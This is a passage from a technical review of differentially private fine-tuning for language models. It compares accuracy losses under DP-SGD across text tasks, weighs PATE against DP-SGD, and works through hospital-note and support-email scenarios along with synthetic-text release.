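DP gives a stronger guarantee than PAC here, even though the limits are equal. DP holds for every dataset, even against an attacker who knows all the records but one. The PAC figure assumes that the attacker knows the pool and the 128 subsets but has no other clue about which subset is real. Since each record is in a random half of the subsets, someone who knew whether a dozen other records were used could usually identify the real subset, and so learn whether Anna's record was used, without reading any tokens.

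PAC privacy also doesn't stop the service from repeating a secret. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani made the 64 adapters whose subsets contained a canary, and only those, vote for the canary's secret token. With b = 2⁻¹⁶, the attacker could no longer tell whether the canary was in the real subset. But the service released the token about half the time, whether or not the real subset contained the canary.

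The size of the noise explains this. With an even split between two tokens, the noise has a standard deviation of 128, while the two votes are only 1.4 apart, so each token is almost equally likely to be released. If only one of the 128 adapters votes for a secret token and the others agree on another, the secret token still has nearly a 50% chance of being released. In PATE with a suitable noise level, a token with one vote out of 128 would almost never win. GPT-2 did not memorise canaries by itself in these tests, even after 4,096 repetitions, but the larger Llama 3 reproduced patients' names after ordinary fine-tuning.

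The resulting service can generate a limited number of tokens before its budget runs out and it switches to a public fallback. It runs about five times slower than a single model because every token requires all 128 adapters. For images, Zhu and colleagues used 210,000 private labels to train a student model that anyone can query without limit. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani leave the equivalent for text to future work.

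## How much accuracy DP-SGD costs on text tasks

DP-SGD can lower a language model's accuracy by one percentage point or cut its score by nearly half. The size of the drop depends on the task, the amount of private data and how much the model learned in pretraining, so ε alone is not enough to predict it.

The usual reference points are two papers, by Yu and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, that first circulated in 2021. Both showed that private fine-tuning works well when it starts from a strong pretrained model. Newer work covers larger models and harder tasks. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) trains a model to solve reasoning problems. *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (Çano and Habernal, 2025) studies longer texts. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (Dufour and Duncan,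 2025) covers assigning diagnosis codes to hospital notes. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Krithika Ramesh and colleagues) measures factual errors.

| Year | Task and score | Model | Training examples | ε | With DP | Without DP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | MNLI, inference between sentences (%) | RoBERTa-large | 393,000 | 6.7 | 87.8 | 90.2 |
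| 2021 | QQP, duplicate questions (%) | RoBERTa-large | 364,000 | 6.7 | 87.4 | 92.2 |
| 2021 | QNLI, matching questions to answers (%) | RoBERTa-large | 105,000 | 6.7 | 90.8 | 94.7 |
| 2021 | SST-2, film-review sentiment (%) | RoBERTa-large | 67,000 | 6.7 | 95.3 | 96.4 |
| 2021 | E2E, restaurant sentences (BLEU) | GPT-2 | 42,000 | 3 | 61.5 | 69.5 |
| 2021 | E2E, restaurant sentences (BLEU) | GPT-2 | 42,000 | 8 | 63.2 | 69.5 |
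| 2021 | DART, sentences from facts (BLEU) | GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | 63,000 | 6.8 | 43.8 | 48.1 |
| 2025 | Diagnosis codes (micro-F1) | Llama 3.2, 1B | 44,778 | 6 | 0.304 | 0.521 |
| 2025 | Cause of death, via synthetic texts (%) | Phi-4, 14B | 6,000 | 1 | 84 | 88 |
| 2025 | Book genre, via synthetic texts (%) | Phi-4, 14B | 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| 2026 | Supported claims, AI articles (%) | GPT-J, 6B | 20,355 | 8 | 31.6 | 37.7 |
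| 2026 | Supported claims, science articles (%) | GPT-J, 6B | 20,355 | 8 | 53.5 | 56.1 |
| 2026 | GSM8K, school maths (% of gain kept) | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | about 7,500 | 8 | 90 | 100 |
| 2026 | CommonsenseQA (% of gain kept) | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | about 9,700 | 8 | 45 | 100 |

In the two rows marked "via synthetic texts", a fine-tuned model generated texts, and a separate classifier was trained on them. The last two rows give the share of ordinary training's improvement that private training kept and the sizes of the standard training sets.

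### The 2021 results

Private training lowered accuracy on the four classification tasks by 1.1 to 4.8 percentage points. These losses look small partly because the scores are so high. Private training raised the error rate by about a quarter on MNLI and by almost three-quarters on QNLI. Even so, average accuracy over the four tasks was 90.3%, much higher than the 83.9% that the best earlier private method reached at a looser ε of 8.

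The losses were larger on text generation. On the restaurant sentences, GPT-2 lost 8.0 BLEU points at ε = 3 and 6.3 at ε = 8. An older type of network, trained without pretraining or privacy, scored about 65 on this task, so pretraining made up for most of the loss from the noise. On DART, the loss shrank slightly with model size, from 5.1 points for GPT-2 Medium to 4.3 for GPT-2 XL. Even so, GPT-2 XL scored 43.8 with privacy, while the much smaller GPT-2 Medium scored 47.1 without it.

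Li and colleagues also fine-tuned DialoGPT on Persona-Chat, a set of more than 100,000 utterances by people playing invented characters, and asked people to rate its replies from 1 to 5. The replies averaged 2.82 at ε = 3, 3.09 at ε = 8 and 3.26 without privacy, while replies written by people averaged 3.74. Each average has a margin of error of about 0.26, so the ratings are too imprecise to distinguish ε = 8 from training without privacy. Perplexity was worse at ε = 8, at 16.8 compared with 14.3 without privacy.

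### Reasoning, summaries and long texts

Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning. For each private problem, the model wrote several answers, a program checked them, and training made the better ones more likely. Zhao and colleagues clipped a single combined gradient for all the answers to a problem, as person sampling does for all of one person's texts, so the ε = 8 guarantee covers the whole problem.

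On GSM8K, the private model kept 90% of the non-private gain, but that gain was small. It scored 3.2 points higher than a control with the same noise and no reward signal. On MATH, which is harder, it kept 85% of the non-private gain and beat the control by 2.7 points. That lead fell to 1.3 points when the scoring also accepted correct answers in the wrong format, so about half of the lead came from better formatting. On CommonsenseQA, the model had more to learn, and a non-private run with the same settings finished 5.8 points ahead.

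At the same ε, private supervised fine-tuning did worse than reinforcement learning on maths and brought no measurable improvement on either test, even when the model trained on full worked solutions. It matched reinforcement learning on CommonsenseQA, where the target answer is only four tokens long. One plausible reason for the difference is that the clipped gradient has to convey all the details of a long solution.

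Few published studies compare private and non-private models on summarisation or instruction following. Researchers often score these tasks by win rate, where another language model picks the better of two outputs, so a model's score depends on which model it is compared with. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses win rates for summaries of forum posts, with models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The paper lists batch sizes of 4 to 16 for its DP-SGD baseline. If those are the full batches, the baseline has much more noise than necessary, and beating it would not show that a method beats well-tuned DP-SGD.

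Çano and Habernal fine-tuned five models of 3.8 to 14 billion parameters on three collections: book summaries, posts about mental health, and interviews in which someone describes how a person they knew had died. They then generated new texts and compared ε = 1 with ordinary fine-tuning. Their detailed results for three of the models show damage on every measure:

- **Length.** Texts became 43% to 83% shorter. (The paper's abstract gives the minimum as 77%, but this comes from ordinary texts being 1.77 times as long as private ones, which is a 43% reduction.) In the worst case, the average interview shrank from 184 tokens to 31.
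- **Grammar.** A score based on the number of errors per sentence fell by 9% to 40%.
- **Variety.** The share of distinct word pairs fell by 10% to 29%.

The usefulness of the synthetic texts depended on the task. A classifier trained on differentially private synthetic interviews identified the cause of death with 84% to 87% accuracy, almost as well as one trained on synthetic interviews generated without differential privacy. More than 95% of the real interviews name the cause outright, so the classifier may only have needed to spot a word. Book summaries rarely name their genre, and accuracy at sorting them into 227 genres fell from between 31% and 40% without differential privacy to about 10% with it.

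These figures probably overstate how much DP reduces performance. Çano and Habernal used batches of 8 or 16 and a low learning rate, a combination that did badly in Li and colleagues' tests. Ramesh and colleagues used batches of 4,096, and at ε = 8 their generated articles were only 7% to 11% shorter than those from ordinary fine-tuning. Their looser privacy budget also accounts for some of the difference between the two studies.

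### Factual errors

A private model can write fluently and still get more facts wrong than a non-private one. To measure this, Ramesh and colleagues needed facts that were not in the model's pretraining data, so they chose GPT-J, whose pretraining data is public and stops in 2020. They collected 124 Wikipedia articles on AI, mostly about newer products and companies, and 231 science articles created after the cutoff. They added 20,000 other articles to allow large batches. They fine-tuned GPT-J with LoRA to write an article from its title, with a 512-token sequence as the privacy unit.

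The main measure was FactScore, the percentage of claims in a generated article that the real article supports. A second language model splits each generated article into single claims and checks them against the real one.

| Version of GPT-J | AI | Science | Older articles from the pretraining data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7 | 56.1 | 30.4 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 | 29.5 |
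| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 | 30.6 |
| Not fine-tuned | 32.9 | 52.1 | 29.7 |
| Fine-tuned without DP, but never on the new articles | 30.3 | 52.6 | – |

Private fine-tuning lowered the score by 2.5 to 6.1 points on the new topics. These drops are statistically significant, except at ε = 16 on AI when the test weights topics equally. Private fine-tuning made no clear difference on the older articles.

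Five computer science students then checked a sample of the AI-generated articles from the models trained with ε = 16 and without DP. Where both models had scored at least 50% on FactScore, the students found support in the real article for 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's. The sample covered 30 topics, and the students' judgments about what the source supported often differed from the automatic ones. The measured gap also depends on which model checks the claims. When a DeepSeek model checked the science claims, the gap at ε = 8 was 1.7 points with conservative sampling from GPT-J and disappeared with freer sampling.

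Despite this problem, the private models' articles often had lower perplexity than the ordinary model's, so low perplexity is not evidence that a private model's output is factually accurate.

Ramesh and colleagues attribute the errors to flatter predictions. They start from a 2024 result by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which in rough form is

hallucination rate ≳ share of facts seen only once − miscalibration.

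Miscalibration, the gap between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies, can reduce errors if it makes the model overconfident about facts it has seen. DP noise tends to have the opposite effect. Ramesh and colleagues built a toy model with 25,000 possible statements, 2,000 of them true, and added noise to its word counts. The model produced false statements more often as they added more noise.

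GPT-J's predictions flattened in the same way. As ε fell, the smallest set of next words that covered 90% of the probability grew. This did little harm on older articles, perhaps because the likely words stayed much the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, the private and ordinary models' sets overlapped by about 0.71 on older articles, compared with 0.62 on the new topics. On the new topics, some of the extra probability seems to have gone to wrong answers.

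It is less clear whether DP makes a model invent things or only leaves it ignorant. When prompted about AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google, the private models described a video game and repeated the same false details in several articles. Ramesh and colleagues take this repetition as a sign that DP shifts the model towards particular falsehoods, but the version that never trained on the new articles had much the same problem. On AI topics, the ratio of repeated true claims to repeated false ones was 0.35 for that version, 0.34 for the model trained at ε = 8 and 0.49 for the model trained without DP. On science, the ratios were 0.89, 0.88 and 1.26, respectively.

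Private training at ε = 8 changed GPT-J's predictions more on new topics than on old ones, so the model learned something. The simplest reading is still that the privacy constraint kept it from learning most of the new facts, and it mostly guessed as it would have without the training. In a hospital, a model that has not learned a drug's side effects and makes some up is dangerous whatever the cause.

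### Clinical text

Dufour and Duncan fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA on discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive-care records. The model predicted which of the 50 most common diagnosis codes applied to each summary. Their main metric was micro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed codes and wrongly assigned codes.

The ordinary model scored 0.521, while the private ones scored 0.258 at ε = 2, 0.279 at ε = 4 and 0.304 at ε = 6. For comparison, giving every patient all 50 codes would score about 0.165. At ε = 6, the private model got about 12 of the 50 yes-or-no decisions per summary wrong, and the ordinary model got five wrong. Since an average summary has only 4.5 codes, neither model could work unsupervised, and a clerk would have to delete many of the private model's suggestions.

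Dufour and Duncan recovered some of the loss by training two private 3-billion-parameter models, each with half the privacy budget, and using their output to train the small model. This raised the score to 0.330 at ε = 6, but at ε = 2 it did worse than direct training because half the budget was too little for each model.

A more careful team might get better results than Dufour and Duncan, who ran each experiment once with little tuning, chose batch sizes to fit one graphics card, and used a simpler optimiser for private training than for ordinary training. They also cut the summaries to 512 tokens, about 17% of the average length, which probably made both the private and ordinary models less accurate. However, the privacy guarantee covers each summary separately rather than all of a patient's summaries together.

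Some reported accuracy losses on clinical tasks have little to do with privacy. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports that GPT-2's accuracy on four medical tests fell by 7% to 33% when DP replaced ordinary fine-tuning on clinical notes. The 7% drop was from 26.4% to 24.5% on Clinical Knowledge, a four-option multiple-choice test. Guessing gives 25%, so GPT-2 showed no measurable knowledge on this test even without DP. Qwen3-0.6B, a stronger model, scored 57.4% before any fine-tuning, 26.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 21.5% after private fine-tuning, so most of the drop came from fine-tuning itself.

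### Why losses grow as data shrinks

A small dataset has fewer records to average out the noise. The hospital in an earlier section has 50,000 notes and gets ε = 3 per note with a sampling rate of 2%, 500 updates and σ = 1.11. A hospital with 500 notes could use the same settings and get the same ε at the same δ, but its batches would average 10 notes instead of 1,000. The noise in its average gradient would therefore have a standard deviation of 0.111C per weight instead of 0.00111C, while the useful part of the gradient would be about the same length.

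The smaller hospital can use larger batches, but only up to a point, because a higher sampling rate requires a larger σ.

Having less data also makes ordinary training less accurate, but the effect is less steep than with DP-SGD. For a simple average over n records, the random error from having few records is proportional to 1/√n, while the privacy noise is proportional to 1/n. With a hundredth of the data, the random error is 10 times larger and the privacy noise is 100 times larger.

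On classification tasks, Yu and colleagues averaged 90.3% accuracy with RoBERTa-large at ε = 6.7, using full datasets of 67,000 to 393,000 examples. On similar tasks, Sha and colleagues reported about 76% for the same model with LoRA at ε = 10, using 1,024 private examples per run. Privacy accounts for only part of the 14-point gap, because their settings differed and ordinary training would also do worse with 1,024 examples.

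### Can the noise improve a model?

Mivule (2026) reports in *LLM-CEG* that DP-SGD improved a model's usefulness, by his measure, by 47% to 50%. He fine-tuned DistilGPT-2, which has 82 million parameters, on 300 artificial sentences, such as a patient's name followed by an age, a diagnosis and a prescription. He suggests that the noise DP-SGD adds acts as regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely.

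| | Training loss after 10 passes | Perplexity on general text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without DP | 0.15 | 179.9 |
| ε = 8 | 1.04 | 119.6 |
| ε = 2 | 2.79 | 121.3 |
| ε = 0.5 | 6.08 | 122.0 |

Mivule measures usefulness by perplexity on 50 general sentences with no clinical content. Without DP, the model trained ten times on 300 nearly identical patient sentences, memorised them and lost some of its general English. At ε = 0.5, it hardly learned the patient sentences, so it kept its general English. A model without fine-tuning would probably have done well on this test too, but Mivule does not include one.

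The private models' scores support this explanation. As ε fell from 8 to 0.5, the models stopped learning their task and training loss rose almost sixfold, but general perplexity barely changed. General perplexity therefore can't be used to judge how useful a model is for that task.

Mivule's baseline was also easy to improve without noise. Its training loss averaged 1.00 during the first pass, about what the ε = 8 model reached after ten passes. Stopping the baseline's training after that first pass might have preserved much of its general English. A fair test would compare DP with early stopping and score both models on patient sentences that neither had seen.

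Limiting the influence of each example also limits overfitting, so DP may well help a team that trains for too long. But it doesn't reliably protect general knowledge. Qwen3-0.6B lost more than half of its score on Clinical Knowledge both with and without DP. *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that during training with DP-SGD, Gemma's accuracy fell by 70% on a science test, 10% on a broad knowledge test and 30% on a test of plausible continuations. That training used σ = 0.1, which is too little noise for a useful guarantee. In one of Ramesh and colleagues' experiments, the same σ corresponded to ε = 1,311.

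### Rare words, topics and groups

DP-SGD learns common patterns more easily than rare ones because it adds the same amount of noise however many notes share a pattern. With the larger hospital's settings, each note enters about 10 batches during training. If the gradients of k notes all point in one direction at the full clipped length C, they add up to 10kC. The total noise in that direction has a standard deviation of about 1.11 × √500 × C, or 25C. One note contributes 0.4 standard deviations, and privacy requires that contribution to be small. Five notes contribute two standard deviations, and 500 notes contribute 200.

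That calculation overstates the signal from a rare pattern, because most of a note's gradient concerns other things, such as its style and common words. If only a tenth of each gradient's length concerns a rare drug, it takes about 50 notes to reach the same two standard deviations. Clipping weakens the signal further, because it shortens long gradients the most, and unusual text tends to have long gradients because models usually predict it badly.

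Ramesh and colleagues tested the effect of repetition with invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. They trained GPT-2 for 15 passes, with each fact appearing between 1 and 60 times per pass. Without DP, the model learned even facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it learned only facts that appeared 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none. The exact thresholds may not carry over to real projects, because the test used only five facts at each frequency and 580 fact sentences per pass in total, a very small dataset for DP-SGD.

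Results on real text are similar, with some exceptions. In the book-genre test, the private Phi-4 texts reduced the classifier's accuracy from 40% to 10% and its F1 score from 0.30 to 0.02. The larger relative drop in F1 suggests that the classifier was mostly predicting a few common genres.

The results for diagnosis codes are less consistent. At ε = 6, the F1 score for coronary artery disease, with 11,011 training notes, fell from 0.78 to 0.66. The score for high cholesterol, with 7,429 notes, fell more, from 0.61 to 0.39, but the score for acute kidney failure, with 7,936 notes, fell only from 0.51 to 0.42. The average that counts every code equally fell by 40%, and the score that gives common codes more weight fell by a similar 42%. All 50 codes have many examples, so these results don't show how DP affects rare diseases.

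The same mechanism can harm groups of people. In 2019, Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov trained a sentiment classifier on 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. DP-SGD reduced accuracy more for the smaller group. Çano and Habernal cite a 2024 study by Islam and colleagues in which private fine-tuning increased bias by making it harder for a model to tell positive from negative examples within protected groups. A hospital whose patients mostly speak one language should test its model separately on notes about patients who speak other languages, since a large loss of accuracy on those notes might barely change the overall score.

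### Benchmarks that resemble the pretraining data

Private fine-tuning seems to reduce accuracy least when the pretrained model can already do most of the task. The film reviews in SST-2 are in ordinary English of a kind common on the web, and QNLI takes its passages from Wikipedia, which was part of RoBERTa's pretraining data. Training on such tasks mostly teaches the model which answer format to use, and thousands of examples all contribute to that. Florian Tramèr and colleagues, who objected to calling web text "public", also warned in 2024 that such benchmarks may be a poor guide to performance on sensitive data that looks nothing like the web.

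The Wikipedia experiment compared familiar and unfamiliar material. At ε = 8, DP did not lower GPT-J's accuracy on articles from its pretraining data, but lowered it by 2.6 points on science and 6.1 on AI, the least familiar subject. However, ordinary fine-tuning had improved accuracy on the familiar articles by only 0.7 points over the original model, so there was almost no gain for the noise to reduce.

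A more informative figure is the share of the improvement that survives:

share kept = (private score − original score) / (ordinary fine-tuned score − original score).

For GPT-J on science at ε = 8, the private model keeps (53.5 − 52.1) / (56.1 − 52.1), or 35%, of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning. On AI, the share is about 19% at ε = 16 and below zero at ε = 8. Comparing only the final scores makes the loss look much smaller, since the private science model's score is 95% of the ordinary model's. A hospital can calculate the share of improvement kept on its own notes by also testing the original model. If the share is close to zero, the original model will work about as well without using any of the patients' data.

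## Choosing between DP-SGD and PATE

DP-SGD is the better starting point for most language-model projects. PATE is worth considering when the task has a short list of possible answers, public text similar to the private data exists, and there is enough private data to divide among many teacher models. The table compares what the two methods require.

| | DP-SGD | PATE with a student |
| --- | --- | --- |
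| Public text | None beyond the base model's pretraining data | Unlabelled text similar to the private text |
| Private data | Usually tens of thousands of privacy units | Enough for every teacher to learn the task |
| Access to the model | A gradient for each example | Ordinary training, or prompts alone |
| Computing | Large batches, per-example clipping | Many teachers, each run on every public text |
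| Possible outputs | Any number, including free text | Few, unless the team changes the method heavily |
| Protecting a whole person | A cap on each person's text, and fewer units to hide among | All of a person's text goes to one teacher, at no extra noise |
| What the team can release | The model's weights | The labels and any student trained on them |

The figure of tens of thousands is a rule of thumb from *How to DP-fy Your Data*. It refers to units of privacy, so a hospital that protects all of a patient's data as one unit has to count patients rather than individual records.

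PATE takes less computing than one might expect with 250 teachers, because each note goes to only one of them. A pass over the data therefore processes as many notes as it would for a single model, and it doesn't need per-example clipping. The extra computing comes when the teachers label data for the student model.

The need for public text rules out PATE less often than it once did. Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues (2021) wrote in *DP-SGD vs PATE* that nobody could apply it in medicine where no patient notes were public. A general language model can now write unlabelled notes without seeing any private ones, as one did with film reviews for Sha and colleagues. *Private Text Generation by Seeding Large Language Model Prompts* (2025) states that the public text must come from a similar domain but may be distributed differently. Invented notes may still be tidier than real ones, and a student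 model trained only on tidy notes may do badly on untidy ones.

A team comparing ε values between PATE and DP-SGD should use PATE's worst-case figures. In *A Unified View of Differentially Private Deep Generative Modeling*, Chen, Kerkouche and Fritz (2023) warn that PATE's data-dependent figures are not comparable with DP-SGD's unless the team sanitises them.

### Tests on the same tasks

Few studies compare the two methods on text. *Differentially Private Natural Language Models* (Hu, Habernal and colleagues, 2023) surveys about 70 papers and lists some 35 that add noise to gradients and only a handful that use ensembles. The most useful comparison is in *Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations* (Hanke, Blanchard and colleagues, 2024). It tests three forms of DP-SGD on open models, whose weights anyone can download, against four methods designed for closed models, which customers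 can only query.

All four closed-model methods use prompts and some form of noisy voting. PromptPATE produces a student prompt. In DP-ICL, an ensemble of private prompts votes on every query without training a student, so the privacy budget eventually runs out. DP-OPT uses a local open model to write a prompt from noisy votes, and DP-FewShotGen generates example texts token by token.

The table shows accuracy in per cent at classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), the type of a question (TREC), the sentiment of short phrases (MPQA) and whether a text concerns a disaster. The cost covers training and 10,000 queries at 2024 prices. The privacy budget was ε = 8, except for PromptPATE, which stopped improving at about ε = 0.3.

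| Method and model | SST-2 | TREC | MPQA | Disaster | Average | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PromptPATE, GPT-3 Babbage | 88.8 | 52.8 | 79.0 | 58.0 | 69.6 | $11.44 |
| PromptPATE, Claude 2.1 | 95.7 | 79.3 | 92.1 | 71.0 | 84.5 | $53.60 |
| DP-ICL, GPT-4 Turbo | 95.9 | 16.2 | 90.4 | 70.3 | 68.2 | $138.00 |
| DP-OPT, Vicuna 7B | 89.5 | 65.3 | 80.7 | 65.6 | 75.3 | $2.88 |
| DP-SGD with LoRA, Vicuna 7B | 94.8 | 97.3 | 87.8 | 81.3 | 90.3 | $14.58 |
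| DP-SGD with LoRA, RoBERTa-large | 93.6 | 93.9 | 87.7 | 81.8 | 89.3 | $3.85 |

(GPT-4 Turbo's score on TREC comes from a limit in its interface, which returned only 20 token probabilities per query and could leave out the right label.)

DP-SGD had the best average by about six points, at roughly a quarter of the cost of the best closed model. But this comparison does not isolate the effect of PATE, because PromptPATE used only 400 private examples, although SST-2 has 66,674, and transferred what it learned through a prompt containing a few examples. Even without noise, PromptPATE on Babbage averaged 75.0%, far below RoBERTa-large with DP-SGD, so most of that gap comes from the model and the reliance on prompts. Hanke and colleagues did not test PATE with fine-tuned teachers.

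The gap also narrows at strict privacy budgets. At ε = 0.1, DP-SGD on Vicuna beat PromptPATE on Babbage by 0.6 points on SST-2, 3.5 on Disaster and 4.4 on TREC, while PromptPATE led on MPQA until about ε = 0.6. Vicuna is about five times larger than Babbage, so PATE might have led on more of these datasets if the models had been equal.

The text-generation tests are fairer because both methods ran on the same open models at ε = 8. For these tests, Hanke and colleagues extended PromptPATE so that the teachers write whole answers to public inputs.

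| Task | Vicuna 7B, PATE | Vicuna 7B, DP-SGD | OpenLLaMA 13B, PATE | OpenLLaMA 13B, DP-SGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarising chats (ROUGE-L, overlap with a human summary) | 32.8 | 40.2 | 34.2 | 40.1 |
| Finding the director in a film query (%) | 74.1 | 95.0 | 70.9 | 94.0 |
| Finding the genre in a film query (%) | 41.7 | 74.4 | 33.4 | 76.4 |

Results were mixed on a fourth text-generation task, answering questions about scanned documents. With OpenLLaMA 13B, DP-ICL scored 23.9 on BLEU and DP-SGD with LoRA scored 22.2, but DP-SGD led on the other two measures. Hanke and colleagues say they had little computing time for tuning on this task. A 1-billion-parameter model reached 55.7 when DP-SGD trained all its weights.

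### Who sees the private data

Three of the four closed-model methods send private examples to the company that runs the model, though DP-FewShotGen can avoid this by using a local open model. The fourth, DP-OPT, sends only a prompt written under differential privacy. All four send the company users' queries, which in a hospital would be new patients' notes. The DP guarantee doesn't cover the private examples or queries sent to the company.

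If the hospital runs an open model on its own machines, it sends nothing to a model provider, whether it uses DP-SGD or PATE. But DP-SGD requires an open model, because it needs per-example gradients, which closed models do not provide.

Cost also depends on whether the method trains a student model. DP-ICL, which trains no student, ran every query through 100 prompts to summarize chats, and 10,000 queries cost $449 to $3,419 depending on the model. DP-SGD on BART-Large, a small open model, cost $3.59 including training, and its summaries scored higher. Prices have changed since 2024, but a query to a 100-prompt ensemble still costs many times as much as a single prompt.

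### Effects on small groups

PATE may treat rare categories better than DP-SGD because its teachers train without noise. Uniyal and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, cutting the number of 8s to a tenth of the other digits. With 50 teachers, PATE's accuracy on 8s was about twice that of DP-SGD at the same ε. They suggest that the noise in every DP-SGD update obscures the gradients of a small group. *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (2022) adds that clipping removes more information from groups with large gradients.

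PATE lost this advantage when each teacher's share of the data became too small. With 250 teachers, each had about two examples of the digit 8, and accuracy on 8s fell close to zero. On photographed house numbers, both methods scored below 5% on a digit that was half as common as the others. Guessing would give 10%, so neither method had learned to recognize that digit.

*DP-SGD vs PATE* (Ganev, 2021), a separate paper with the same main title, reports a similar test on image generators. PATE did better overall. But when the digit 8 was a tenth as common as usual, the PATE generator produced no 8s, even without noise, while the DP-SGD generator still produced some. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025) also reports that PATE often does better for this type of generator when the data divides well, which conflicts with the 2023 comparison above.

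All of these experiments on small groups used small networks without language pretraining. A pretrained teacher can learn more from two examples than a small digit classifier can, so PATE may fail at a different point for text. *Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier* (2023) lists the number of teachers, the noise and the student's data among the causes of uneven accuracy in PATE. A team can vary all three in a rehearsal on public data.

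### A hospital with 40,000 notes

A hospital wants to sort 40,000 notes into twelve categories, and it can obtain public medical text. In principle, this suits PATE. With 250 teachers, each gets 160 notes, or about 13 per category if the categories are equally common.

They rarely are. A category with 1% of the notes has 400 in total, or 1.6 per teacher, and about a fifth of the teachers would see none. Using 50 teachers would give each of them eight, but it would also cut the number of labels the hospital can afford. Suppose the worst-case budget is ε = 3 with δ = 10⁻⁵, and the hospital wants a unanimous vote to come out wrong less than 1% of the time:

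- With 250 teachers, σ can be about 54, which allows roughly 500 labels.
- With 50 teachers, σ can be about 11, which allows roughly 20.

The number of labels PATE can release under a fixed privacy budget grows with the square of the number of teachers, because a larger majority allows a larger noise scale σ and the privacy loss per label is proportional to 1/σ². Data-dependent accounting would increase the number of labels, and disagreement among the teachers would reduce it.

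A clinician could also produce five hundred labels on public text by hand in a day or two, with no loss of privacy. The hospital should try this first and use the resulting classifier as a baseline. PATE is more useful when people can't determine the label from the text, such as whether the patient later returned to hospital.

The suitability of DP-SGD depends mainly on how many different patients the 40,000 notes concern. If each note concerns a different patient, the hospital can use the settings from the earlier 50,000-note example, which give an ε of about 3. By the rough calculation in the previous section, 400 notes then produce a signal about 16 times the noise if a tenth of each gradient goes toward the category.

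If the notes come from 4,000 patients with ten notes each, and the guarantee covers whole patients, the same calculation gives a signal only 1.6 times the noise. PATE's privacy budget doesn't change, because each teacher trains on the notes of 16 patients.

If the hospital has tens of thousands of patients, it should use DP-SGD with a local open model. If it has a few thousand patients, fairly even categories and labels that depend on private outcomes, PATE is worth trying. If neither method beats the hand-labelled classifier, the hospital can leave the private notes out of training.

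### A company with three million emails

Suppose a company has three million support emails and wants a model that drafts replies. The choice of method depends on the output here, because a reply is free text and ordinary PATE would need a vote for every token.

Private prediction would quickly use up its privacy budget. At 1,000 drafts a day of 150 tokens each, the company would pass a million tokens within a week. In tests by Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, PMixED kept at most 3% of the benefit of its private data after that many tokens. SeqPATE produces a model that the company can use without limit. It beat DP-SGD on flight-booking chats, but the DP-SGD baseline probably used batches that were too small. DP-SGD with well-chosen settings is the safer choice, and its privacy budget does not depend on how many replies the model writes.

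The dataset is large enough if it comes from many customers. With 600,000 customers and a sampling rate of 2%, each update would average contributions from 12,000 people, so the noise per weight would be a twelfth of that in the 50,000-note example. DP-SGD's weakness with rare facts also matters less here, because the details of an order should come from the company's records through the prompt, and the model mainly has to learn how the company answers.

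Deciding whom the guarantee covers is harder, because every email has at least two parties. *How to DP-fy Your Data* describes a privacy unit in which each email belongs to everyone who sent or received it, with a cap on each person's total. This works badly for a support desk. If 200 agents handle all the mail and the cap is ten emails per person, at most 2,000 of the three million emails remain. The company would do better to remove the agents' names, protect customers, and say plainly that the guarantee does not cover agents.

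The same problem could reverse the choice if the three million emails come from 300 business clients and each client wants protection for all its staff together. DP-SGD would then have only 300 privacy units, and the company should drop the project or negotiate a smaller unit.

PATE would be worth reconsidering for a simpler product. If agents mostly pick from 30 standard replies, the model only has to choose one, and a vote among teachers becomes practical.

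For the DP-SGD model, LoRA may be safer than training every weight. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, ran membership inference attacks on a 1-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on Enron emails at ε = 8. The strongest attack scored 0.73 against LoRA and 0.91 against full fine-tuning (0.5 is random guessing). These scores are a rough ranking at best, because something other than membership probably affected the results. Some of their tests at ε = 0.1 scored as high as 0.80, although a valid guarantee would allow only about 0.53.

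### Releasing only synthetic text

A team can also use DP-SGD to train a generator, have it write artificial notes or emails, and release only those. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) describes this as the dominant way to make differentially private synthetic text. The usual recipe is short:

1. Put a label in front of each private text, such as "billing, refund".
2. Fine-tune a language model on these with DP-SGD.
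3. Prompt it with the labels and collect as many texts as needed.
4. Keep the generator locked away, or delete it.

The synthetic texts carry the generator's privacy guarantee because post-processing preserves differential privacy, so people may read, label, filter and share them freely. This helps most when several teams need the data, or when staff must look at examples to find out why a model fails. A team can also use the texts to fine-tune a model that is too large for DP-SGD, or a closed model, whose provider then sees only synthetic text. Attackers have less information to exploit because they never have the generator's weights.

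The drawback is lower quality, since the generator must learn to write the whole text even if the final task needs only a label. *SynBench* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) measured this on nine medical, financial and legal datasets. One contained 4,971 hospital discharge summaries with 21 groups of diagnoses. The researchers trained a medical text classifier on real summaries and on synthetic ones from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, then tested it on real summaries.

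| Training text | Micro-F1 (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Real summaries | 76.3 |
| Synthetic, no DP | 70.7 |
| Synthetic, ε = 4 | 63.5 |
| Synthetic, ε = 1 | 62.3 |
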